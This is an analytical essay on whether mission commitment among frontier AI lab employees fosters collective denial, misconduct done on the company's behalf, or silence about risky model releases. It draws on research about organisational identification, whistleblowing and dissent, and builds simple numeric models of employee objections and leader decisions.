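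| | Colleagues face the news | Colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| She faces it | 0 | −10 |
| She denies it | −0.5 | −9 |

The same person with the same information would therefore be a realist in one group and a denier in the other. Everyone gets 0 in the first group and −9 in the second, but nobody in the second would do better by being the only one to face the news. With these numbers, both outcomes are possible when *s*, how much people care about hope, is between about 0.19 and 0.30. Below that range everyone faces the news, and above it everyone denies it. Someone working alone, with α at 1, would get −8.5 from denial and 0 from facing the truth, so she would not deceive herself.

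Bénabou calls this spread of denial among colleagues mutually assured delusion. It happens only when colleagues' denial harms an employee. If their optimism helps her, as it might in a sports team, the bad news is easier to bear and she has less reason to deny it.

Beliefs also spread down a hierarchy more easily than up it. If a manager ignores bad news, a worker may lose her job, whereas the manager loses little if a worker puts too much effort into a doomed project. The worker therefore has more reason to join in her manager's denial than he has to join in hers, and she ends up sharing his view without being told to.

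Colleagues may all refuse to listen to someone who reminds them of bad news. If they value hope highly enough, facing the truth would make them all feel worse at that moment. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Yet they would have been better off if they had agreed beforehand to protect anyone who brought bad news.

### How well the model fits a lab

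Bénabou expects collective denial where a complex new technology is usually profitable but could be disastrous, and where people have a lot at stake and cannot easily get out. AI labs seem to fit this description. He notes that employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had on average 58 percent of their pension portfolios in its shares, and most never moved the money elsewhere. Lab employees with valuable shares are in a similar position. If the danger is human extinction, they cannot escape it by resigning, but neither can anyone else, so this cannot explain why lab staff would be more prone to denial than other people.

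The model also fits badly because many lab staff say openly that AI could kill everyone. Nolan pointed out that Hubinger's estimate, above 10 percent, was close to a typical answer in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI. The typical respondent gave a 10 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from losing control of advanced AI. So Hubinger, at least, does not seem more hopeful than his field. Marks said that senior employees are the most concerned, so leaders are unlikely to be spreading denial of the danger, although they could be spreading realism in the way Bénabou describes.

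If staff are in denial about something, it is more likely to be θ, the value of having their company in the race. An employee can admit that AI might kill everyone and still have hope if she thinks her work makes that less likely. Giving up that belief would mean accepting that she and her friends are adding to the danger. Their continued work would make this harder to accept, as it does in the model.

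However, the people in Bénabou's model receive clear bad news, while lab staff get very little evidence about whether the world would be better off without their company. A researcher who still believes in her lab may not be ignoring any bad news. The hope that stronger models will work out how to make their successors safe is easier to test, since staff can watch whether models get better at this. Staff who became more hopeful after each success but no less hopeful after failures would appear to be in denial.

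### Misconduct on the company's behalf

People may also do wrong for their employer out of loyalty. Psychologists call this unethical pro-organisational behaviour. *Why employees do bad things for companies they love*, an article from Brigham Young University, gives examples such as lying to placate customers, selling unsafe products and shredding documents.

Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, expected employees to act unethically for their organisation more often the more strongly they identified with it. In two field studies, employees who identified strongly were more likely to do so when they also believed strongly in returning favours. According to BYU, the researchers surveyed hundreds of workers and were surprised that believing in the company's mission was not enough by itself to lead to this behaviour.

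Later research found a modest link between identification and this kind of misconduct. Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations*, combined 31 samples totaling 8,861 people and estimated a correlation of 0.188, which means differences in identification account for about 3.5 percent of the variation in misconduct. The correlation does not show which came first, since someone who has bent the rules for her company may identify with it more to feel better about what she did.

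Luan, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)*, drew on 67 studies of 20,957 people. They also found that UPB was positively linked to both identification with the company and moral disengagement, the habit of persuading oneself that ordinary moral standards do not apply. People for whom being moral was an important part of their identity engaged in less UPB. Ethical leaders made staff less inclined to excuse wrongdoing, but they also had better relationships with their staff, which went with more misconduct on the company's behalf. This fits what Umphress and colleagues found about returning favours. Some staff at a lab with widely admired leaders might bend a rule because they feel they owe it to those leaders.

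Self-interest seems to matter more than loyalty, though. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (Steele, Rees and Berry, 2024) compared the two explanations across existing studies. On average, this kind of misconduct correlated at 0.33 with traits and attitudes linked to self-interest, but only at 0.09 with those linked to helping others. An employee who hides a fault in a product may be protecting her bonus. At a lab, where many employees own shares, the same act could both serve the mission and make her richer, so it would be weak evidence that her commitment to the mission had corrupted her.

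Being part of a good cause might also make people feel freer to do something bad, an effect known as moral licensing. List and Momeni suggest that this explains the increase in shirking in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*. A lab employee might feel that she had done her duty by choosing the most careful company, and then check her own work less carefully.

But the workers in that experiment cheated the firm itself, so they were hardly harming others out of loyalty to it. The effect also doesn't always appear. Burbano's online workers did extra work after a message about their employer's charitable giving. In another experiment, an employer's social responsibility substantially reduced lying by workers, by about as much as making them sign an honour code.

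### What zookeepers accept

A study of zookeepers provides better evidence that a mission makes people accept more. For *The call of the wild*, Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed American zookeepers and then surveyed keepers from 157 zoos in the US and Canada. Those who felt a calling were more likely to see their work as a moral duty and to sacrifice pay, comfort and personal time for it. They also tended to earn less, and Thompson told BYU that managers might be paying them less because they knew these keepers would not quit.

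The same people held their zoo to a higher standard. Thompson said they could become "a thorn in management's side" because they felt moral outrage at decisions they disagreed with. So although their calling made them accept more hardship for themselves, it also made them less tolerant of bad conduct by their employer. This counts against the third step of the claim if "accept more" means tolerating more danger to others.

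Someone with lab commitment worries that if their own lab takes more care, rival companies will do harm. A keeper has no reason to think that better care at her own zoo will make animals elsewhere suffer, so the zookeepers are a better guide to staff who have only goal commitment.

### Agreement, wishful thinking and private doubt

An employee who fears AI but keeps building it could be in any of three states of mind. She may have thought through the company's argument for building it and agree. Her belief may be motivated, held because she could not bear for the argument to be false. Or she may privately doubt the argument and stay for the pay, her friends or the interest of the work. She would turn up to work and defend the company in all three cases.

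Staff who sincerely agree with their lab may do so because the evidence persuades them or because the belief suits them. *Egoistic norms, organizational identification, and the perceived ethicality of unethical pro-organizational behavior* (2020) proposes that some employees do wrong for their organisation because they believe it is right. These employees would be honest about their beliefs, so to tell the two reasons apart, researchers would have to look at how people's beliefs respond to evidence and to their own interests.

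| | Reasoned agreement | Motivated belief | Private doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to news | Good and bad news count equally | Good news counts for more | Bad news changes her mind but not what she tells others |
| Anonymous answers | Same as her public ones | Same as her public ones | More sceptical than her public ones |
| Effect of owning more shares | Little change in belief | More faith in the company | More reason to stay, but no more faith |

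Bénabou describes experiments that could serve as models for some of these tests. Eil and Rao repeatedly gave people information about how they ranked in intelligence and attractiveness. People revised their estimates by roughly the right amount after good news but too little after bad news. A lab could ask its staff to forecast the results of safety tests and compare how much they revised their forecasts after good and bad results.

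Mayraz told some people they would buy at a future price and others they would sell at it. Each group's predictions leaned towards the price that would benefit them, even though they were paid for accuracy. Labs cannot hand out shares at random, but researchers could ask the same employees for forecasts before and after they sold some of their shares.

People's choices outside work can reveal private doubts. Cheng and colleagues studied managers who had worked in mortgage securitisation, the business of turning home loans into investments, before the 2008 financial crisis. These managers were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than property lawyers or than financial analysts who covered other industries. People who secretly expected prices to crash would not have bought then, so many of the managers probably believed in the market they were helping to inflate.

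Coxon's resignation is similar evidence about his own beliefs. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Because he gave up his shares, his warnings are hard to dismiss as marketing, but his choice does not show what the people who stayed believe. Carlsmith decided to accept shares for now and left open giving them up later. He acknowledged that they could bias him, which gives him a reason to check for bias but does not remove it.

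Coxon's report that senior people express more fear in private is also hard to interpret, because an executive could be more frightened than she admits and still sincerely think that her company should continue. An anonymous survey would therefore need to ask both how dangerous AI is and whether the company should continue. It should also ask what would make each person want the company to stop. Someone who has reasoned her way to agreement should be able to answer, and if the event she named later happened, researchers could see whether she changed her mind.

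## Whether commitment makes dissent more costly

An employee can agree that her company should build AGI and still think it is about to release a model too early. Whether she says so depends partly on what she expects to lose by speaking up. According to the fourth step of the claim about labs, she has more to lose than a colleague who works there only for the money.

### What an objector can lose

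| Possible loss | Does it grow with commitment? |
|---|---|
| Money and equity | No |
| Career prospects | Only slightly, with lab commitment |
| Friendships and standing | Yes, with organisational identification |
| Identity | Yes, with organisational identification |
| Influence over how AI turns out | Yes, with goal commitment, and more steeply with lab commitment |
| Help given to rivals or critics | Yes, with lab commitment |

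A dismissed employee forfeits the same unvested shares whatever she believes. A reputation for disloyalty also hurts anyone who wants another job in the industry, although an employee committed to her lab may not want one.

Dissenters risk losing friends and standing at work. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) note in a review that people who took part in questionable conduct often denigrate those who spoke out against it. According to *Redefining Loyalty*, groups are most likely to reject members who deviate when the deviation looks selfish or unjustified, or when the group feels insecure about its position. Rejection may also help hold a group together during uncertainty or conflict with another group. A lab that sees itself in a close race with less careful rivals could easily meet these conditions.

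Someone whose sense of self depends on belonging to the company has more to lose if her colleagues start treating her as an outsider. But she would also find it painful to belong to a company she was ashamed of, so identifying strongly with it can make her either less or more likely to dissent.

Helping the other side can feel worse than the harm it does. Gershon and Fridman (2022), in *Individuals prefer to harm their own group*, asked people in the US and the UK to alter real donations to organisations on opposite sides of political disputes, such as the one over abortion. Some participants had to either add $1 to the opposing side's donation or take $1 away from their own side's. Only 25.8 percent chose to help their opponents, and people with strong views were the least willing. In a second experiment, participants would on average let their own side lose $3.85 before they would give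 the other side $1, and 28 percent gave up their side's entire $10. (The median was only $1.50, so the most determined people raised the average a good deal.)

An employee who takes a safety concern to a journalist helps her company's critics, and if she delays a release she also helps its rivals. She may be reluctant to do either, even when the company would gain more from the correction than its opponents. But this reluctance depends partly on what people think their own side approves of. In another of their experiments, Gershon and Fridman changed participants' beliefs about what others on their side would do, and the share who chose to help the opposing side rose from 39 to 58 percent.

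### When caring more leads to an objection

The condition given earlier for objecting, *p* × *v* > *c*, put every loss into *c*. Some losses matter more to people who care about the outcome, so it helps to separate them. The following inequality is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An employee objects if

*m*(*p*Δ − *qL*) > *K*

Here *m* is her commitment, meaning how much she cares about how AI turns out. The chance that her objection changes the decision is *p*, and Δ is how much better things would be if it did. The chance that the company sidelines her for objecting is *q*, and *L* is how much good she could have done with the influence she would lose. *K* is what she would lose personally, including money, career and friendships.

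Suppose *p* is 0.05, Δ is 100, *q* is 0.3 and *K* is 2. The expected benefit of objecting, *p*Δ, is then 5. Her decision depends on how much she thinks her influence is worth.

| Value of the influence she could lose (*L*) | *p*Δ − *qL* | She objects if |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | *m* is above 0.4 |
| 10 | 2 | *m* is above 1 |
| 20 | −1 | Never |

Someone who cares only about pay, with *m* at 0, never objects, because objecting would leave her worse off by 2 and achieve nothing she values. If *L* is 0 or 10, people who care enough object. If *L* is 20, nobody does, and the people who care most have the strongest reason to keep quiet. Objecting would leave someone with *m* at 0.5 worse off by 2.5, and someone with *m* at 3 worse off by 5. With these numbers, caring more starts to discourage objecting when *L* rises above about 16.7.

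So in this example, people stay silent because they believe their own company is indispensable, which raises *L*, not because they care about the goal. An employee who thinks several companies, or a regulator, could do equally well can take her skills elsewhere if her managers stop listening to her. An employee who thinks AI will turn out well only if her company leads would see little value in having influence anywhere else, so to her, losing her place would mean losing most of her chance to help.

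She also has to believe that she matters to the company. A junior engineer might think her lab is indispensable but that she is easy to replace, so her *L* would be small. A safety researcher who isn't committed to the lab could still have a large *L* because she thinks her own project is unusually valuable and needs the lab's models.

Commitment to the lab can discourage an employee from objecting even if nobody would be sidelined for it. If delaying a release would help a less careful rival, she values the delay less. Suppose this lowers Δ by 30, from 100 to 70. With *L* at 10, *p*Δ − *qL* is then only 0.5, and she objects only if *m* is above 4. If she thinks the delay would do more harm than good, Δ is negative and she has no reason to object.

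Organisational identification affects dissent through *K*. If the prospect of rejection by colleagues raises *K* from 2 to 4 for an employee who identifies strongly with the lab, then with *L* at 10 she objects only if *m* is above 2, rather than 1. This makes objections rarer, but caring enough about the goal can still lead her to object, whereas when *L* is 20 no amount of caring about it will.

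Commitment to a lab is less likely to silence people when the danger is very large. If Δ is 1,000, the expected benefit is 50, and even someone who puts *L* at 20 will object if *m* is above about 0.05. Commitment is more likely to suppress objections to the smaller risks a lab takes every year, which can add up to a large one.

Committed employees may also overestimate *L*. People sometimes keep quiet about a small problem to save their influence for a bigger one. Suppose someone values her influence at 20 because she expects to make four more objections, each with an expected benefit of 5. If she reasons the same way each time, she will never make any of them, and her influence will be worth 20 only if her ordinary work does that much good.

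### Why attached employees often speak up

*p* is fixed in the inequality, but managers may take an objection more seriously when it comes from someone they consider loyal. Hirschman thought that loyalty delays exit, which gives people time to speak up, and makes them more effective when they do.

Jung and Choi (2025), in *Voices of Loyal Members*, tested this idea on 455 cadets at a military institute in South Korea. The cadets rated how strongly they identified with the institute. About two weeks later, a randomly assigned peer rated how much each cadet made recommendations, suggested changes and expressed opinions others disagreed with. Supervising officers separately rated the cadets' performance.

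Cadets who identified more strongly spoke up more, by 0.28 standard deviations for each standard deviation of identification, after controlling for how well they got on with their commander and how supported they felt. Among strong identifiers, those who spoke up more also had better performance ratings (a coefficient of 0.26). Among weak identifiers, speaking up had no statistically significant association with ratings (−0.06).

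This supports Hirschman, with reservations. The institute officially encouraged cadets to speak up, and a good rating does not mean an officer acted on what a cadet said. The results are also correlations, so cadets may have identified with the institute partly because it listened to them. Jung and Choi mention an earlier study that found no relationship between speaking up and affective commitment (emotional attachment to an employer), so liking the company may not be enough to make people speak up.

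Lab commitment could make an objector less persuasive, because she can't credibly threaten to leave. If her manager knows that she considers every rival reckless, he can expect her to stay whatever he decides. He has more reason to listen to someone with only goal commitment, who might leave for another lab, a university or a regulator.

*Relationship between organizational identification and employee voice*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies of other workplaces, also found that people who identified more with their organization tended to speak up more. The strength of this association depended on the scales researchers used and on common method variance, the artificial agreement that can appear when, for example, the same person answers questions about both identification and speaking up. Jung and Choi partly avoided this problem by asking peers, rather than the cadets themselves, whether the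 cadets spoke up.

Speaking up can mean suggesting an improvement or warning of a problem, and most safety dissent is a warning. *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (2017) found that suggestions are associated with better job performance and warnings with worse. Commitment to the organisation was also related differently to each. Evidence that loyal staff make more suggestions is therefore a weak guide to whether they will oppose a release. However, Jung and Choi cite another meta-analysis that links identification with the organisation to both.

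*Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations* found that people who identify strongly with their employer also engage in somewhat more misconduct on its behalf, so their loyalty does not always lead them to correct their employer.

### When loyal people break with the group

Packer's normative conflict model could explain why attachment to a group sometimes discourages dissent and sometimes prompts it. People who identify strongly with a group follow its norms, meaning what it normally does or expects, unless they think those norms are harming the group. In that case, they care enough about the group to challenge the norms, even if doing so hurts them somewhat. People who identify weakly with the group and dislike a norm are more likely to distance themselves than to try to improve the group.

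In Jung and Choi's account of the model, people who identify strongly with a group can maintain an "uneasy silence" about a problem until their discomfort becomes overwhelming. In a lab, the most attached employees could therefore object only after a release.

In two experiments by Packer and Chasteen, people who identified strongly with a group were willing to challenge a norm after thinking about how it could harm the group, but not after thinking about how it could harm individuals. In a third study, strong identifiers recalling past disagreements with their groups said they had spoken up for the good of the group.

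Studies of workers found a similar pattern. *Loyal rebels?* studied constructive deviance, or breaking an organisation's rules in order to help it. Among students with jobs, stronger identification with the organisation was associated with more constructive deviance only when they saw a serious conflict between how things were done and how they should be done. Among working adults, the association appeared only when the conflict made them uncomfortable.

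How people think about a decision also seems to affect whether they dissent. Two experiments in *The Motivational Dynamics of Dissent Decisions* encouraged some participants to think more abstractly, which tends to bring long-term goals to mind. Among these participants, those who identified strongly with their group were more willing to dissent than those who identified weakly. A lab employee may therefore be less likely to object when she is thinking about next week's release date than when she is thinking about what the company should become.

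Ethical leaders might weaken this effect. *The double-edged sword effect of ethical leadership on constructive deviance* proposes that they reduce the conflict employees perceive, partly by improving the organisation's rules and partly by persuading employees that the rules are legitimate. Fewer objections would be a good sign if the rules had improved, but employees who had been persuaded might be trusting their leaders about a practice that was still dangerous.

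In Packer's model, an employee with lab commitment has a reason to object to some dangers and not others. She might report a security weakness that could let a rival steal her company's AI model, because the theft would harm both the company and the mission as she understands it. She is less likely to oppose a risky release that would extend the company's lead. An employee with goal commitment could object to either.

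### Loyalty to colleagues or to the public

Other research finds that loyalty makes people less willing to report wrongdoing. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, ran five studies with online workers. They defined whistleblowing broadly, as reporting someone's unethical behaviour to a third party.

In the first study, 83 people said how likely they would be to report offences ranging from taking $1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. The more they valued fairness relative to loyalty, the more willing they tended to be to report, with a correlation of 0.28.

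Waytz and colleagues then asked 142 people to write short essays on why fairness is more important than loyalty, or the reverse. On a seven-point scale, willingness to report an offender averaged 4.98 among those who had defended fairness and 4.47 among those who had defended loyalty. The gap was small when the offender was a stranger (5.48 against 5.37) and much larger when the offender was a close family member (4.44 against 3.56). A repeat with 151 people produced a somewhat smaller overall effect.

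Another 135 people recalled a real occasion when they had either reported someone they knew or chosen not to. Those who had reported the person rated fairness above loyalty as a motive, by 7.98 to 4.72 on a ten-point scale, while those who had kept quiet rated loyalty higher, by 7.55 to 4.51. Some may have settled on a respectable reason only afterwards.

The fifth study measured behavior. After writing about fairness or loyalty among online workers, 157 participants saw poor work that a previous worker had supposedly done. They could recommend excluding that worker from future studies and say whether he had broken the rules. Reporting scores averaged 4.36 out of 7 in the fairness group and 3.72 in the loyalty group. Reporting an unknown worker takes much less courage than accusing a friend or an employer, but the result shows the effect is not limited to imagined situations.

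These results need not contradict Packer's. In his model, a loyal member dissents to help her group, whereas reporting a friend to the authorities usually harms the friend. The effect of loyalty depends on whether the objection would help or hurt the people she feels loyal to. Waytz and colleagues suggest presenting whistleblowing as loyalty to society as a whole.

Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) similarly argue that whistleblowers choose between competing loyalties as well as between loyalty and fairness, and that reminding people of the broader groups they belong to may make reporting easier. Goal commitment resembles loyalty to a broad group, since anyone could benefit if AI turns out well. Lab commitment ties the same goal to a much smaller group, the company, so harming it can feel like harming everyone.

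Public service motivation is probably the best-studied form of that wider loyalty. Brewer and Selden (1998) studied federal whistleblowers using data from the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which oversees the federal civil service. The whistleblowers acted out of concern for the public interest. They were also high performers who reported strong commitment to their jobs and high job satisfaction.

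In *The Causal Effect of Public Service Motivation on Ethical Behaviour*, Meyer-Sahling, Mikkelsen and Schuster report that three later studies also found that employees with more public service motivation were more willing to report ethical problems, while a fourth found no robust relationship. Correlations like these may partly reflect people's wish to look good in surveys. So they ran an experiment with more than 5,000 central government employees in Chile, asking some about their public service motivation before the questions on reporting and others afterwards. Employees who were prompted to think about their motivation first were more willing to report ethical problems to management.

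Reminding people of their motives doesn't always change what they intend to do, though. In *Activating employees' motivation to increase intentions to report wrongdoings*, a survey experiment with 11,728 healthcare workers, van Roekel and Schott (2025) found that such reminders made people slightly more willing to report patients but no more willing to report colleagues. *Additional intervention evidence* reports that prompting college-age Americans to think about helping others improved neither their ethical intentions nor their behaviour, even though those with more public service motivation had more ethical intentions to begin with.

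Reminding people of the harm silence can do may be more effective. Brechner Center's *Study* (2025) describes an experiment with 716 Italian civil servants. Some read about how whistleblowing affects their own psychological health, some read about how it affects their community, and the rest read nothing about its effects. Stressing what the community loses when people keep quiet worked best. That message draws attention to Δ rather than *K* in the inequality.

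Most of these experiments measured intentions, which are weak evidence of what people do when their jobs are at risk. The healthcare result is the most discouraging for labs, because a safety objection often means criticising colleagues' work. Still, none of the studies suggests that caring about the public makes people less likely to speak up. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* reports that concern for others and loyalty were the key factors associated with whistleblowing, although people expected organisational factors to matter much more.

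### Why people enforce norms they reject

Employees may also misjudge how many of their colleagues share their doubts. *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?* (Li and Van den Steen, 2019) models how people can end up punishing dissent they privately agree with. It builds on Van den Steen's earlier work on why managers want employees who share their beliefs. Managers and colleagues cannot see beliefs, so they judge people by their actions. This gives people who don't share the favored beliefs a reason to act as if they did.

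Suppose five employees each choose publicly between a fast and a slow strategy. A majority can then vote colleagues out, and those who remain will later make other decisions in private. Three employees prefer the fast strategy and two prefer the slow one. At first everyone chooses honestly, so the three can see who disagrees. They vote the other two out because they don't want to depend on what those two would later decide in private.

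Two newcomers both prefer the slow strategy. One hides this by choosing the fast strategy in public. The other is one of the rare people who always act on their beliefs, so she openly chooses the slow strategy. The three original employees vote to remove her, and so does the newcomer who secretly agrees with her. Three out of five is already a majority, but he votes with them because votes are public and abstaining would give him away.

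The four remaining employees all appear to prefer the fast strategy, but one of them privately prefers the slow one. Li and Van den Steen call this a leverage effect, because norms make a belief look more common than it is. Once nobody can vote him out, he goes back to the slow strategy when he makes decisions in private.

They find that such norms are more likely when the organisation is attractive, because people then have more to lose from exclusion, and when people give up little by conforming. Both conditions seem to apply to frontier labs, where jobs are highly desirable and an employee gives up very little by nodding when a colleague calls a critic naive.

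Norms are also more likely when people depend moderately on each other's decisions. If they do not depend on each other at all, nobody bothers to enforce a norm. If they depend on each other too much, dissenters would rather leave than conform. As a simplified example, suppose a place in the organisation is worth 10 to a hidden dissenter, pretending reduces that value by 2, and each of his four colleagues' decisions reduces it by 1. Staying is worth 10 − 2 − 4 = 4, so he conforms. If each colleague's decision reduces it by 3, staying is worth 10 − 2 − 12 = −4, so he has no reason to fear being voted out.

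Leaving helps an employee less if he fears a catastrophe. In the model, people who leave no longer suffer from their former colleagues' decisions, but a dangerous AI system could harm former employees too. If he would suffer the same loss of 12 after leaving, he is better off staying at −4 than leaving at −12, and he still has a reason to conform. Strong concern about the outcome may therefore not drive dissenters out of a lab the way it would at an ordinary company.

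A norm can also outlast the people who believed in it. After enough turnover, employees may no longer know who really supports it, so each keeps enforcing it in case the others support it. Everyone could even know that nobody agrees with the norm and still follow it, because each person is unsure whether the others know this too. If people learned what their colleagues really thought, the norm could collapse quickly.

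People whose views are already known have less reason to pretend otherwise. Carlsmith has said publicly that Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the AI race, so he would gain little by hiding that opinion from his colleagues. An employee whose views aren't known has more reason to hide them, and she is also easier to punish if she is junior.

The model shows only that such norms are possible, and labs may not have them. Lab staff talk openly about the dangers of AI, so any norm of this kind would probably concern narrower questions, such as whether their company should keep racing. To test for one, researchers could anonymously ask staff for their own views on that question and what they believe their colleagues think. A large gap between staff's actual views and what they believe their colleagues think would suggest that people were concealing their doubts.

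### Three employees with the same concern

Suppose Ruth, Tom and Helen work on the same team and all know that their company plans to release a model before its safety tests are complete. Ruth is there for the pay. Tom cares about how AI turns out but thinks other organisations could do good work too. Helen cares exactly as much as Tom but believes only this company can be trusted to lead. As before, *p* is 0.05, Δ is 100, *q* is 0.3 and *K* is 2.

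| | Commitment (*m*) | Influence at stake (*L*) | *m*(*p*Δ − *qL*) | Objects openly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 | Irrelevant to her | 0 | No |
| Tom | 2 | 5 | 7 | Yes |
| Helen | 2 | 20 | −2 | No |

Ruth and Helen both keep quiet, but for different reasons. Ruth would object if it benefited her, perhaps because an accident could wipe out the value of her shares or because she might later be blamed for the accident. Helen would stay silent even if objecting didn't hurt her personally, because she thinks it would do more harm than good. She would object only if she thought that the company was less likely to sideline her, that her influence mattered less, or that her objection had a better chance of succeeding, with 8 percent instead of 5 being enough.

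Helen might still raise her concern privately. Suppose speaking to her manager has a slightly lower chance of changing the decision, 0.04, but only a 0.05 chance of getting her sidelined and a personal cost of 0.5. The left side of the inequality is then 2(4 − 1) = 6, so she speaks to him. Tom would do the same, but if the manager ignored them both, only Tom would take the matter further. Lab commitment may therefore affect how people object more than whether they do. A count of only public objections would miss Helen's.

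Ruth says nothing in either case. If a lab replaced people like Tom with people like Ruth, hoping for a workforce less attached to the mission, it would hear fewer objections.

If Tom objects openly, his colleagues will watch how Helen reacts. Her support would make his objection more likely to succeed and make him harder for the company to sideline. But she may fear for her own standing and join the people calling him disloyal, even though she shares his concern about the release. If their disapproval raises Tom's chance of being sidelined from 0.3 to 0.8, the left side of his inequality falls from 7 to 2, which no longer exceeds his personal cost, so he keeps quiet too.

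## How like-minded staff change what leaders decide

Because leaders need their staff's effort, staff can restrain them without objecting aloud, as in Besley and Ghatak's model. The economists Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009) show in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* how this affects the weight a leader gives to evidence. They use "dissent" to mean that a leader and the person who carries out her decisions want different things, whether or not anybody objects. In a 2005 draft, Landier and colleagues call the mechanism "passive resistance", which they describe as a lack of enthusiasm and initiative.

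### When a leader heeds a warning

Suppose a leader has to choose between releasing an AI model now and delaying it for more testing, and an engineer will carry out her choice. The two options are equally likely to be the right one. Before choosing, the leader gets evidence that points to the right option with probability α. A "warning" here means evidence that favours delay.

The leader's choice succeeds only if it is right and the engineer works hard on it. Otherwise it is worth nothing to either of them. The leader values a successful release at 3 and a successful delay at 1. The engineer values success at 0.8 if he prefers the option she chose, and at 0.4 if he does not. For him, the downside of working hard is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1, and he works hard only if he expects to gain more than that amount. So the probability that he works hard is the probability he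 assigns to the choice being right, multiplied by the value he puts on its success.

Suppose the engineer sees the evidence too. Let *d* be the value he puts on a successful delay and *r* the value he puts on a successful release. After a warning, the leader expects

- α × α*d* × 1 from delaying
- (1 − α) × (1 − α)*r* × 3 from releasing

She therefore delays if

(α/(1 − α))² > 3*r*/*d*

In a mixed company, where the engineer prefers delay, 3*r*/*d* is 1.5. The leader delays if α/(1 − α) is above √1.5, which means warnings must be right more than about 55 percent of the time. In a matched company, where the engineer shares the leader's preference for release, 3*r*/*d* is 6, so α/(1 − α) must be above √6 and warnings must be right more than about 71 percent of the time. If warnings are right 65 percent of the time, the same leader will heed a warning in the mixed company but ignore it in the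 matched one.

At 65 percent, the matched engineer is still slightly more likely to work hard on a release (probability 0.28) than on a delay (0.26), even after a warning. With this engineer, the leader expects 0.294 from releasing and 0.169 from delaying, so she releases. The mixed engineer would work hard on a release with probability 0.14 and on a delay with probability 0.52, so the leader expects 0.147 from releasing and 0.338 from delaying, and she delays.

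Out of 100 such decisions, the matched company would release 50 models that needed more testing. The mixed company would release about 18, and would delay about 18 that were ready. (Real releases are presumably not as finely balanced as this.)

The same argument applies if the leader and her engineer both prefer delay. They would then ignore fairly good evidence that a model was ready.

### What disagreement costs

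The mixed company makes better decisions than the matched company but gets less effort from its engineer. When the evidence favours a release, its engineer works hard with probability 0.26, compared with 0.52 in the matched company. The table shows how often each company makes the right choice and carries it out well.

| How often warnings are right | What the mixed company does after a warning | What the matched company does after a warning | Success rate, mixed | Success rate, matched |
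|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | Releases | Releases | 10% | 20% |
| 57% | Delays | Releases | 19% | 20% |
| 65% | Delays | Releases | 25% | 22% |
| 80% | Delays | Delays | 38% | 38% |

If warnings are too unreliable to change anybody's mind, the mixed company just has a less willing engineer. It does better than the matched company when warnings are right between about 59 and 71 percent of the time. Above that, the matched company heeds them too. So in this example disagreement helps only if the evidence is good enough to act on but too weak to persuade people who would rather not believe it. A lot of safety evidence about new AI models is probably of this kind.

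These success rates leave out harm to other people, because a wrong release has a value of zero in the model rather than a negative value. If a wrong release could cause a disaster, the mixed company would be preferable in a wider range of cases. Even with warnings that are right only 57 percent of the time, it would release about 22 AI models that needed more testing, rather than 50. But half-hearted work could also be dangerous if the leader released a model anyway and a reluctant engineer did the safety checks carelessly.

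In the 2005 draft, Landier and colleagues also consider the case where one option is usually right. If carrying on as before is nearly always the right choice, a company does best when everyone prefers it. When it is less certain when to change course, the company does best with a leader who wants change and staff who are wary of it. The second result would fit an AI lab with an ambitious chief executive and cautious engineers, as long as she needs their effort.

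A leader may depend less on her staff's willingness to work than Landier and colleagues' model implies. They at first assume that she cannot pay for effort, but labs pay a great deal. In Carpenter and Gong's experiment, piece rates nearly doubled the output of students who were mismatched with the mission. If AI models take over more of the engineering, leaders will need willing staff less, so staff will restrain them less even if staff opinions stay the same.

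### Whether mixed companies last

In Besley and Ghatak's model, employers and workers with the same mission pair up because both gain. But Landier and colleagues find that disagreement within a company can still be the best arrangement, even when employees can choose their employer or leaders have real authority over hiring.

A leader's orders are more credible in a mixed company. Suppose now that only the leader sees the evidence, and that it is right 79 percent of the time. In the matched company, she would order a release whatever the evidence showed. Her engineer knows this, so he thinks a release is only 50 percent likely to be right and works hard with probability 0.4. In the mixed company, she follows the evidence because she would lose too much of her engineer's effort if she ignored it. When she orders a release, he can be 79 percent sure that it is right, even though he would have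 preferred a delay.

The leader then expects 0.62 in the mixed company and 0.60 in the matched one. The engineer expects 0.12 from working for a leader who disagrees with him and 0.08 from working for one who agrees with him but ignores evidence. Neither has a reason to look for someone more like-minded. But the leader's gain is small with these numbers, and if the evidence were right only 75 percent of the time, she would rather hire someone who agreed with her.

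The chief executive would also rather hire a like-minded engineer if he could see the evidence for himself, because she would not need to convince him that she was following it. In the earlier example, with visible warnings that are right 65 percent of the time, she expects 0.65 in the matched company and 0.42 in the mixed one, although the mixed one succeeds more often. A board that wanted good decisions would choose an engineer who disagreed with her. At a lab where safety results circulate widely, mixed teams may therefore depend on someone other than the chief executive having a say in senior appointments.

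### Who looks for evidence

So far, nobody has had to look for the evidence. In Itoh and Morita (2015), *Information Acquisition, Decision Making, and Implementation in Organizations*, the person who will do the work also has to find the evidence. The paper opens with the example of *The Godfather*. The president of Paramount had refused to cast Marlon Brando, so the director, Francis Ford Coppola, put together a screen test and a list of reasons, and won the studio over. If Coppola had agreed with the studio, he would have had less reason to gather that evidence.

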